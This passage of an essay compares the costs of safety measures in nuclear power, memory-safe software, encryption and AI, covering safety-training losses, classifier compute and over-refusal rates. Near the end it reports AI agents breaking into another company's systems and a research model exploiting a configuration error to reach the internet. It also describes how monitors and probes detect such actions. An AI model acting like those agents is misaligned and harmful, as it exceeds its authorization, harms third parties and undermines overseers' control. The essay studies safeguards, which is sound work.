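Spangler and colleagues used a cost model to project how reactor costs might fall in the United States, where the Vogtle reactors cost about $15,000 per kilowatt by Liu's estimate. They expect overnight costs per kilowatt of $10,000 for the second plant, $7,800 for the third and $6,200 for the fourth. The number of plants doubles between the second and the fourth, so the implied learning rate is 38%, far above the 8% that Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found for repeated projects by the same firm. Part of the projected fall would be a one-time saving from avoiding the mistakes of a first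 attempt.

Earlier projections for the same design now look too low. World Nuclear News' *AP1000 remains attractive option for US market, says MIT* describes an assessment, made while Vogtle was still under construction, that the next American AP1000s could cost $2,900 per kilowatt. The newer projection for the second plant is more than three times as high. Spangler and colleagues call their figures preliminary and warn investors not to rely on them.

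American regulation is also changing. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026 and to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor. He also told it to reconsider the assumption that even a tiny dose of radiation carries some risk, in proportion to its size, and the requirement to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable.

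Any effect on construction costs will take years to appear, since even a fast project lasts about five years. It will also be hard to interpret. Reactors may get cheaper without any loss of protection if the commission does the same review in less time, but if it allows higher doses, some of the saving may come from weaker protection, as it did at American coke ovens.

### Whether the cheaper reactors were as safe

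Escobar Rangel and Lévêque compared the construction cost of French reactors with the share of output each reactor lost to unplanned problems and the number of automatic emergency shutdowns it had. Reactors with better records on these measures had cost more to build, which suggests that some of the rise in cost paid for real improvements. But later reactors in each series also tended to have better records than the first ones. Repeating a design may therefore have both improved safety and lowered cost. These results rely on the same two composites as the estimates of learning, so they are no more reliable.

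China's domestic designs of 2005–2011 were relatively cheap, but after the Fukushima disaster in 2011 the government decided that it needed safer ones. The first reactors of the new designs cost more and took longer to build. Later ones seem to cost about as much as the older designs, so China may have added protection without a lasting increase in cost. If the figures hold up when the plants are finished, this will be the most encouraging precedent in the nuclear industry.

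South Korea's falling costs look less reassuring because investigators found in 2012 and 2013 that suppliers had forged safety documents for reactor parts. The authorities shut down several reactors. The forgeries mean that some parts had not met the standard the utility was paying for, though they don't show that forgery caused the fall in cost.

Accident records cannot settle the question because serious accidents are too rare. Suppose 58 reactors run for ten years, a total of 580 reactor-years. If the true rate is one serious accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none is 94%. If the reactors are ten times as dangerous, the chance is still 56%, so a country could build much less safe reactors and go decades without a serious accident.

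## Benchmarks and field data on secure software

Programmers can measure how much a protection slows a program by compiling the program with and without it, running both versions on the same computer and comparing the times. Nobody can build the same nuclear reactor with and without a safety rule to make such a comparison. The difference in running time, called the overhead, is highly repeatable. *Intel MPX Explained* (Oleksenko, Kuvaiskii and colleagues, 2017) reports that results typically varied by about a third of one per cent over ten runs of each test program. But an overhead is only the unit cost of one protection in one program, and it can be very different in the next program.

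### Memory errors and bounds checks

Programs written in C and C++ can refer to memory by address. If a program sets aside room for ten numbers and then asks for an eleventh, C will normally fetch whatever comes next in memory, which could be part of a password. An attacker who controls such requests can steal data or take over the program. Austin, Breach and Sohi, in *Efficient Detection of All Pointer and Array Access Errors* (1994), distinguish spatial errors, which reach outside the bounds of the intended object, from temporal errors, which use an object outside its lifetime, for example after the program has released the object's memory for reuse. They cite a study in which these two kinds made up nearly half of the reported software errors examined in an IBM operating system.

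A bounds check compares each memory access with the object's limits and stops the program if the access falls outside them. Suppose a loop adds up 1,000 numbers using four instructions for each, and a check takes two more. The program then executes 6,000 instructions instead of 4,000, an overhead of 50%. If the compiler can work out how far the loop will go, it can check the last position once before the loop starts. The overhead is then two instructions in 4,000, or 0.05%.

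### How the overhead fell

Austin and his co-authors replaced each pointer, the variable that holds an address, with a record that also held the object's starting address, its size and a unique code. Before each access, the program checked that the code was still on a list of live objects and that the address was within range. This caught every spatial and temporal error, but their six test programs executed 130–540% more instructions, even though the method checked both ends of the range with one comparison. They had not yet used the compiler to remove redundant checks.

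In 2012 Google engineers reduced the average slowdown from checking for memory errors during testing to 73% with a tool called AddressSanitizer. *AddressSanitizer*, by Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, compares this with slowdowns of 20 times for Valgrind and 10 times for Dr. Memory, two tools that work on already compiled programs and detect a somewhat different set of errors. AddressSanitizer keeps one byte of notes for every eight bytes of memory, recording which of the eight the program may use. It puts forbidden zones around objects and keeps released memory off limits for a while. Each check needs only one extra memory read because simple arithmetic gives the location of the note, whereas some older tools had to search a table. The compiler also adds the checks after most of its optimizations, so it doesn't add checks for memory accesses it has already removed.

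AddressSanitizer reduced the slowdown partly by using more memory, and the test programs used 3.37 times as much with it. It also misses errors that the 1994 method would catch. It can miss an access far beyond the end of one object if the access lands inside another valid object, and it can miss an access to released memory once that memory is back in use. Checking only writes cut the slowdown to 26% but left reads unprotected.

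AddressSanitizer doesn't seem to slow programs down any less than it did in 2012, despite many years of heavy use, so this safeguard shows no obvious learning curve. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, the current documentation from the compiler project that maintains the tool, gives a typical slowdown of 2x, or 100%. That may not be a real increase, because the 2012 test switched off a default feature that slows down some programs.

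Intel built bounds checks into its processors with Memory Protection Extensions (MPX), released in 2015, which added instructions for comparing an address with an object's limits. Oleksenko and his co-authors tested MPX on 38 programs and found an average overhead of about 50%, roughly the same as AddressSanitizer on the same machine. The processor could hold only four sets of limits at a time, so programs with more pointers had to keep the rest in memory and look them up in two stages. Depending on the compiler, five or eight of the programs failed to build or run correctly. MPX also did not detect temporal errors and could miss spatial ones in programs that run several tasks at once. Intel has since dropped it.

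Oleksenko and colleagues thought that a protection needed an overhead of no more than 10–20% to have a chance of everyday use. Google has since got far below that. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) reports an average overhead of 0.30% across its production services, which include Search, Gmail and YouTube. Google switched on checks in the C++ standard library, a collection of ready-made components such as resizable lists. A list already keeps track of its own length, so the check needs no separate record of the limits. Several other things kept the cost down:

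- The compiler removed redundant checks.
- Google used records of how its programs run in practice to help the compiler speed up the busiest parts, although the overhead was small even without this.
- Engineers found an unnecessary check, and removing it cut the overhead from 0.35% to 0.30%.
- In a handful of places where speed was critical, developers kept unchecked accesses and reviewed them carefully.

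The four protections differ in what they cover as well as what they cost:

| Protection | Average or range of overhead | Spatial errors | Temporal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe pointers, 1994 | 130–540% | All | All |
| AddressSanitizer, 2012 | 73% | Most | Many |
| Intel MPX, 2017 test | About 50% | Most | None |
| Google's hardened library, 2024 | 0.3% | Those in standard library structures | None |

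Much of the fall from 73% to 0.3% therefore came from checking less. Broader protection still has a high overhead. *AEGIS* (2025), a system for running existing C programs in a memory-safe way, slowed benchmark programs by 67% on average, while two rival systems in the same test slowed them by 97% and 117%. These figures exclude the time programs take to start and stop, so the full overhead may be higher.

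Even simple bounds checks can slow some code considerably. *Cross-Layer Characterization and AI-Assisted Diagnosis of C-to-Rust Performance* (2026) compares C programs with versions in Rust, a language that checks bounds by default. On an AMD processor, the Rust version of one sorting program took 1.68 times as long as the C version with checks and 1.23 times as long without them, so the checks slowed it by about 37%. They slowed matrix multiplication by 11%, and removing them from three other programs made less than a 10% difference. Chandler Carruth, a Google engineer, explains that the 0.3% is an average for the company's whole production fleet, dominated by a few very busy services that large teams constantly tune. A company without such teams might see a larger slowdown.

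### One-off costs and bugs found

The 0.3% also leaves out the work of introducing the checks. Google ran them in its tests for more than a year, which exposed hundreds of bugs that developers had to fix, and then took several months to extend them to production. For a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing, even 0.3% is $30 million a year, and Google says it had to commit substantial computing resources.

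The checks uncovered more than 1,000 bugs at Google, some of them over a decade old, and the company expects them to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 a year. Crashes from invalid memory accesses fell by 30%. Google doesn't put a value on the saved debugging time, so outsiders can't tell whether the checks save more than they cost.

Other companies can now adopt the checks with much less effort. *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025) describes the rollout and Google's collaboration with Apple on the implementation. Herb Sutter, a C++ expert, reports that the 2026 version of the language includes a hardened standard library. In Arrow's model of learning, firms benefit for free from what others have learned, and here the knowledge is spreading through a common standard. That standard should reduce the one-off cost for later adopters, but each will still have old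 bugs to fix.

### Rust in Android

Hardening suits Google's existing C++, which a presentation by Google (2025) puts at around a billion lines, but the company increasingly uses Rust for new code. The Rust compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and normally rejects code that might use the memory after its release. The program still has to check bounds as it runs, but preventing most temporal errors adds little run-time overhead because the compiler has already checked for them.

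According to The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell by more than three quarters, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. Because their number also fell, the lower share can't be explained only by other bugs becoming more common.

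Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, was more surprised by the effect on development. He compared Rust with C++ on several measures:

| Measure | Rust compared with C++ |
|---|---|
| Revisions before a change is accepted | About 20% fewer |
| Time in code review | About 25% less |
| Share of medium and large changes that Google later reversed | About 75% lower |

Reversing a change is disruptive because it can delay other teams and lead to an investigation and then new procedures. If the language causes these differences, Rust has a negative safety tax during development, because the safer method is also faster.

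Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size, excluded code from outside Google and noted that many of the same developers write both languages. He also followed the figures over several years, during which the share of Rust changes that Google reversed kept falling while new Rust code overtook new C++ code in volume. If Rust had looked good only because its early users were unusually skilled or keen, its advantage should have shrunk as more people took it up. Its advantage in review time grew noticeably between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep suspects this was because the Android team had gained experience with Rust.

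These figures don't control for the difficulty of the work. Developers may choose Rust for new components with few connections to the rest of the system, while a C++ change more often touches old code that many other parts depend on, so two 200-line changes can carry very different risks. A better test would compare changes by the same developer to components of similar age and complexity, or assign the language at random. The figures also exclude the one-off costs of training developers and making Rust work alongside C++. Google produced all the data and has a large stake in the success of its Rust programme.

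Vander Stoep's most striking number is a 1,000-fold reduction in the density of memory vulnerabilities. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, a rate of 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million in its C and C++. One case is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but even if Google was lucky and would normally have found five or six, the density would be only about 1.1 per million lines, some 900 times lower than in C and C++. The age of the code is a bigger problem. People have had many years to find the vulnerabilities in old C++, while much of the Rust is new, so the true difference could be smaller than 1,000-fold, although it is probably not small.

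The one vulnerability never reached a public release. It was an overflow in an image-processing library, in a section of "unsafe" Rust, where programmers can bypass some of the compiler's rules. About 4% of Android's Rust code is unsafe. Separate protections in Android's memory allocator would have stopped an attacker from exploiting the bug, and Google is now trying to get its partners to make that allocator mandatory. Android therefore still uses the older safeguards alongside Rust. Vander Stoep hopes that safer code will eventually let Google recover some of the performance it gave up for security, but he gives no example of this happening.

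### Web encryption

Website operators once encrypted little more than login and payment pages, partly because they expected encryption to overload their servers. In January 2010 Google made encryption the default for Gmail. Adam Langley, one of its engineers, reported later that year that encryption accounted for less than 1% of the processor load on the company's front-end machines, and that Google had needed no additional machines or special hardware. Faster processors and software had helped, as had resuming earlier connections without repeating the most demanding calculations. Processors have since gained instructions that speed up encryption further.

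For smaller sites, the greater obstacle was often the certificate, a digital document that lets a browser confirm it has reached the right site. Owners usually had to buy one, install it and remember to renew it. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that opened to the public in December 2015, issues free certificates and automates the whole process. It reported in 2020 that the share of page loads using encryption had risen from 58% in June 2017 to 81%.

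Websites get the certificates free because sponsors and donors pay for them, but the cost of issuing them also fell. In 2017 Let's Encrypt served about 46 million sites on a budget of $2.61 million, or 5.7 cents per site. By 2020 it served 192 million on $3.35 million, or 1.7 cents per site. Both figures are actual costs of the same service, so the fall doesn't come from correcting a bad forecast. Most of it came from spreading a nearly fixed budget over four times as many sites, which was possible because software did work that people had done before.

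### Formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. In 2009 an Australian team announced a proof of this kind for seL4, the small core of an operating system. The C code had about 8,700 lines, and designing and writing it took 2.2 person-years. The proof had about 200,000 lines and took some 20 person-years, including nine spent on tools and methods that later projects could use. At 1,760 working hours a year, the labour for each line of C was:

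| Proof work | Person-years | Hours per line of C |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including reusable tools | 20 | 4.0 |
| Work specific to seL4 | 11 | 2.2 |
| The team's estimate for a similar kernel | 6 | 1.2 |

The last row is a forecast, and even if it is right, the proof would take nearly three times as long as the original programming. Changing the program later also means repairing the proof. But the proof gives seL4's users much stronger assurance than testing can, provided that the specification is right and the hardware works as the proof assumes.

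AI could greatly reduce these costs, because writing proofs is mostly skilled labour and a computer can check the result. In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. He argued that a model does little harm by writing nonsense, because the proof checker will reject an invalid proof. He expected the difficulty to shift to writing correct specifications, which no proof checker can do.

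Verina, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether language models can write code, specifications and proofs for small programming problems. The best models at the time wrote correct code for most of the problems but completed fewer than 5% of the proofs in a single attempt. Models have improved quickly since then, so that score is a poor guide to what they can do now. Small problems also don't show what it would cost to verify and maintain something the size of seL4, which has thousands of lines that depend on one another. A fair measure of that cost would include computing, repairs after each change and the time experts spend on specifications.

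### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two types of attack on the processors in most of the world's computers. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and carries them out early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces that an attacker can use to infer passwords and other secrets. Processor designers had used this technique for decades without treating the traces as a serious danger.

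The fixes made existing computers slower. To stop Meltdown, developers separated the operating system's memory from that of ordinary programs, which slowed programs' requests to the operating system. Linux developers estimated the typical slowdown at around 5%, with a worst case of about 30% in a networking test. The computers gained no new features, so the whole slowdown was due to security.

That slowdown has since shrunk for some programs. In 2022, Behrens, Belay and Kaashoek, computer scientists at MIT, measured the effect of the fixes on several generations of processors. For programs that rely heavily on the operating system, the slowdown had dropped as much as tenfold, to about 3%, because newer processors no longer needed the fixes that slowed them most. But a test of JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, still ran about 20% slower, because the hardware changes had not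 helped with the fixes it needed. Programs that mostly do calculations had never slowed down much.

New attacks also kept appearing. In 2022, four years after Spectre was disclosed, researchers in Zurich disclosed Retbleed, which could get past one of the standard defences against Spectre on some older processors. The new fixes slowed those machines down again, with an overhead that the researchers put at 14% for AMD processors and 39% for Intel ones.

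### Attackers and the patching burden

Car designers can study crashes for decades under the same laws of physics, but software developers, like developers of AI safeguards, face attackers who look for gaps in the current protections. Memory errors now account for less than a fifth of Android's vulnerabilities, and Rust's memory protections were not designed to prevent the rest.

The main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities added about 14,700 entries in 2017, 29,000 in 2023 and 48,000 in 2025. The danger has grown less than these counts, because more organizations can now add entries and Linux kernel developers began adding their own in 2024, often for bugs that may have no practical use to an attacker. But even a harmless entry creates work, since companies have to check whether they use the affected software and decide whether to update it.

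AI is adding to this work. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. Shortly before, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had stopped paying rewards for bug reports because they were spending too much time on worthless ones, often written with AI.

Suppose that finding a bug costs $10,000 and fixing it costs $2,000. A company that finds and fixes ten a year spends $120,000. If AI cuts the cost of finding a bug to $100, each one costs only $2,100 to find and fix. But if the company then finds and fixes 200 a year, its annual bill rises to $420,000. Its users are safer, but it spends more than three times as much. It may have to, because attackers can use the same tools to find the bugs it doesn't fix.

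The increase in spending could be temporary if most of the bugs come from a backlog in old code. Spending would fall once developers cleared the backlog, so long as new code contained fewer bugs. Google's hardened library exposed many old bugs when the company first switched it on, and developers had to fix those only once. Spending would stay high if AI helped developers write code faster than anyone could check it, or if attackers could exploit another type of flaw that nobody had been looking for, as with Spectre.

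## Repeated measurements of what AI safeguards cost

AI developers can measure how much a safeguard reduces performance or adds computation by testing a model with and without it, much as programmers measure how much a bounds check slows a program. Finding a trend requires repeated tests. The best repeated measurements cover two safeguards: training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. Training mostly reduces performance, while classifiers mostly use more computing power.

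### Training on human feedback

The earliest results came from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which tested simple ways of making a language model helpful, honest and harmless, such as adding guidance to its prompt. These methods did not make large models perform worse, and their benefits grew with model size.

Developers then turned to a stronger method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, and reported minimal losses on public language tests. People also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable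 numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. If the tax is measured by the compute needed to match the unaligned model, as Leike proposed, it was strongly negative for the tasks users gave the model and slightly positive for some of the tests.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that the effect of RLHF depended on model size. Small models got much worse on a wide range of tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before on tests that gave them only a question, and as well as before when the tests also included a few worked examples. This is probably because RLHF made them better at working out what kind of answer was needed, which worked examples would have shown them anyway. Models that had already learned to program also got better at programming.

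Later work found losses as well. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. The best remedy they found was model merging, which blends a model's parameters from before and after RLHF. According to the survey, a slight loss remained even with such remedies.

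### Safety training for reasoning models

In late 2024 and early 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek released reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Safety training could now damage this reasoning ability as well. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They tried two sets of examples. Those in DirectRefusal contain a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, while those from SafeChain contain long reasoning before the response.

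They then gave the model three tests of mathematics and science, along with 1,000 new harmful questions:

| Model | Average score on the reasoning tests | Harmful questions that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After training on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After training on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered the reasoning score by only seven points. But a loss of reasoning ability did not guarantee any protection. On another reasoning model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered the score on a graduate-level science test from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

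The training took ten minutes with DirectRefusal and fifteen with SafeChain on eight high-end chips, so counting only the money spent would have made safety look almost free.

The 31-point loss is probably larger than a commercial developer would see. Huang and colleagues deliberately used a simplified procedure, in which the last stage of training consisted only of harmful questions. DeepSeek reports that the final stage of training for its R1 model covered safety and reasoning together.

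### Attempts to recover the lost accuracy

Other researchers soon tried to get the same protection for less. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the DirectRefusal examples but limited how much the training could change the model. A model stores most of its parameters in large grids called matrices. Ordinary training can alter every number in a matrix, whereas LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the matrix W alone and learns a small correction:

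W' = W + (α/r) × BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns, A is a short, wide one with r rows, and α sets the strength of the correction. If W is 5,000 by 5,000, ordinary training can adjust 25 million numbers, while LoRA with r equal to 1 adjusts only 10,000. Earlier research had suggested that refusing harmful requests depends on very few directions inside a model, so a small correction might be enough to teach a model to refuse.

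In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's tests on three DeepSeek models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, LoRA made the models about as safe as full training did and kept their reasoning close to its original level. The 14-billion model lost a little on coding and the 8-billion model on competition mathematics, while the smallest model improved on some tests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test deliberate attempts to get round the training, which they considered a job for other defences. LoRA also did not help preserve the models' ability to follow instructions, so it may not protect other skills.

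Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the training examples caused the problem. Researchers usually take these examples from a different model, so training on them also pushes the model being trained towards an unfamiliar way of writing. Xie and colleagues had the model restate each example in its own words before training on it, and discarded restatements that rambled or commented on the task. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a related method in which the model generates its own safety examples, and claims a good balance of safety and reasoning for two families of models.

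Xie and colleagues tested three sets of examples on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in the original study. It averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests before any safety training:

| Safety examples | Reasoning after ordinary training | Reasoning after training on restated examples |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% |

With DirectRefusal, restating the examples recovered 30 of the 39 points lost, or about 77%, while the average safety score fell from 99.5% to 96.3%. With STAR-1, which had caused a smaller loss, restating them recovered only about a fifth of it. In all three cases, the model remained at least nine points below its starting level.

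The most ambitious claim comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, who say that their method effectively eliminates the tax. They train the model on safety and reasoning together and correct the safety training whenever the two conflict. Let s be the change to the parameters that would improve safety fastest, and r the change that would improve reasoning fastest. If s·r, the product that measures how far the two agree, is negative, they replace s with

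s' = s - (s·r / |r|²) × r

Suppose a model has only two parameters, r is (1, 0) and s is (-3, 4). Then s·r is -3, and the corrected change, s', is (0, 4), without the part that would have harmed reasoning. But the immediate gain in safety is proportional to s·s', which is 16, compared with 25 without the correction, so the model learns safety more slowly. The correction replaces some of the loss in performance with extra training. It protects reasoning only to the extent that each step is small and the reasoning examples are representative.

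Their results are much better than those of 2025:

| Model size | General score before | General score after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.9% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| 14 billion | 73.4% | 73.8% |
| 671 billion (one knowledge test only) | 86.6% | 85.3% |

Most of these differences are too small to interpret. For the three smaller models, each average covers five tests. One is a mathematics competition with only 30 questions, so one more correct answer on it raises the average by 0.7 points.

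Much of the drawback of safety training seems to have shifted from weaker reasoning to unnecessary refusals. Sun and colleagues also tested harmless prompts, many written to look suspicious. The original model refused 4.7% of them. After safety training it refused 47.7%, and extra training on harmless prompts lowered this only to 22.3%. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, because most of their questions don't resemble harmful ones. The published safety scores of the 7-billion-parameter model match those of the version without the extra training, so its general score of 64.8% probably belongs to the version that refused nearly half of these prompts. A developer would also want to know the general score of the version with the extra training.

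The studies also used different models and tests, so their figures don't form a single series. Xie and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both measured the effect of STAR-1 on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. It lowered scores by 17 points in one study and four in the other. If the choice of model and tests can change the loss by 13 points, nobody can attribute the whole fall from 31 points in 2025 to almost none in 2026 to better methods. The comparisons within each study are more reliable, and they consistently show that careful training lowers scores less than crude training does.

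The longer history is less encouraging than recent trends. By 2022 the alignment tax looked small or negative for large models. It then reappeared in reasoning models, and researchers needed new methods to reduce it again. This fits Leike's warning that a technique with a low tax may not stay adequate as models change.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published the clearest series of measurements, for classifiers that stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation. One classifier checked what the user wrote and another checked Claude's answer as it appeared, and either could block the conversation. The prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Better training and thresholds reduced this to 1.74% for the same topics.

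A version that covered only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute that Claude needed to answer. Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% from the compute needed to process text in a sample of real queries, assuming efficient software. The refusal figure came from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and chance alone could easily have moved it by 0.1 or 0.2 points.

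A year later Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared an updated version of this design with three newer ones:

| System | Compute (first design = 100) | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then an expensive one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
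| Check inside Claude, then an expensive classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last system used about one twenty-ninth of the compute of the first. The paper's headline figure of a 40-fold reduction compares it with the second system, which used the most compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the extra compute at roughly 1%. This is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%.

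The 23.7% and 1% figures are still not strictly comparable, because the older one is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer one is for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model, so the relative figures in the table better show how much cheaper the classifiers themselves became.

Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, they fell by only about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The two figures differ partly because developers choose how suspicious a classifier must be before it blocks anything. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to refuse about 0.1% of a public collection of conversations, a stricter limit than Sharma and colleagues had used. The remaining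 refusals are also spread unevenly. The first generation raised refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions, and the check inside Claude flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

The classifiers seem to have saved compute without giving up protection, unlike the memory protections whose overhead fell partly because they checked less. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the first design's rate, they would have found about four. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence that the final system is stronger, but there is no sign that it is weaker.

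However, one company made these measurements on its own product, and they cover only two generations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* appeared in the proceedings of ICLR, a peer-reviewed conference, but reviewers don't normally see a company's private traffic. Two generations are too few to estimate a learning rate, and the changes between them were design changes, which Wright's law does not describe.

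### How the new design saved compute

Anthropic first switched to a classifier that reads the question and answer together, because some answers look harmless unless the reader knows the question. Reading every answer this way required a larger model, and compute rose by 50%.

Anthropic then stopped running its best classifier on every conversation. Instead, a model about a third as expensive screened them all and sent the roughly 10% that looked suspicious to the better classifier. The company also moved to a newer classifier and faster software, which on their own cut the cost of the better classifier to about a third of what it had been. Because the cheaper model could only refer conversations, its mistakes used some extra compute but did not lead directly to refusals.

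By this stage the cheap model accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost. The final design replaced it with a linear probe, which reuses numbers that Claude has already calculated while writing its answer. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the conversation is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difference in computation with Google's openly available Gemma models. Probing a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), while running a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

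A rough calculation reproduces the saving. Let the cost of running the expensive classifier on every conversation be 1:

- With the cheap model, the cost is 1/3 for reading everything plus 1/10 for the closer looks, or 0.43.
- With the probe, reading everything costs almost nothing, and the expensive classifier looks at 5.5% of conversations, so the cost is about 0.055.

The second figure is about an eighth of the first, the same reduction Cunningham and colleagues report. Google's hardened C++ library adds little overhead for a similar reason, since it checks a length the program already records. The saving also resembles Gooen's concentrated safeguard, in which a developer spends heavily on the few actions that need it.

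This classifier uses 1% of Claude's compute, so making it more efficient can save at most that much. The future total cost of safety therefore depends mainly on which other safeguards developers have to add.

### New costs at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI added an expensive safeguard in the same year. In July 2026, during a test, some of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring to cover much more of what its models do with tools. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning they can see. OpenAI wants an alert within 30 minutes.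 If staff can't rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work.

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system adds 20% to the compute of the activity it monitors. Like Anthropic's system, it uses a check inside the model that calls on something more compute-intensive, but its relative overhead is about 20 times as large. Anthropic's system looks for a few kinds of forbidden information in conversations, while OpenAI's has to judge whether a long series of actions amounts to unauthorized access, data theft or an attempt to escape control. A company that ran both on the same traffic would use about 21% more compute, nearly as much as the first generation of Anthropic's classifiers added by itself. The overhead of OpenAI's system may fall, as that of the classifiers did, but so far the only figure is the developer's own estimate.

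Delays were the larger burden. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release while it strengthened the systems in which it trains and tests them. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting for upgrades to their environments. Help Net Security reports that meeting the new standards took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to research, but OpenAI did not give a dollar figure.

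In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October with internet access blocked. According to a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the pause lasted 11 days and also covered the company's own use of its most advanced models.

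The two pauses total 25 days, or about 7% of a year. That is far less than the 50% that Yudkowsky suggested safety might add to a project, but the two figures measure different things. The pauses did not stop all work, and some engineers used the time to make repairs that will help later models. However, the 25 days exclude the longer wait for the largest training run and any work that slowed without stopping.

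How much of this belongs in the alignment tax is also debatable. A careless rival would have ignored the incidents and kept training, so the lost time is a real disadvantage. But some of the work was ordinary computer security, which any company with valuable secrets would eventually have to pay for. Acting late also added to the cost. Nuclear builders found it much more expensive to change a plant after pouring the concrete, and OpenAI similarly had to move work already under way into safer environments. Building those environments first would still have cost money but probably caused less disruption.

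The upgrades are mostly a one-off cost, like fixing the bugs Google had to deal with when it first switched on its library checks. The monitoring is a recurring cost. The pauses could be either. Two pauses within a few months suggest that more capable models keep exposing new weaknesses, but they could also reflect a backlog that OpenAI has now largely fixed.

### Using AI to do the safety work

AI may reduce the cost of finding and building safeguards, which so far has gone largely to skilled labour. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers mainly on examples that other models had written from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. To cover a new danger, they could revise the list and generate new examples. Xie and colleagues found that as few as ten examples were enough to train a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests effectively, so data for this kind of training may cost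 little anyway.

OpenAI also used AI to test its repairs. Before restarting training in October, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models.

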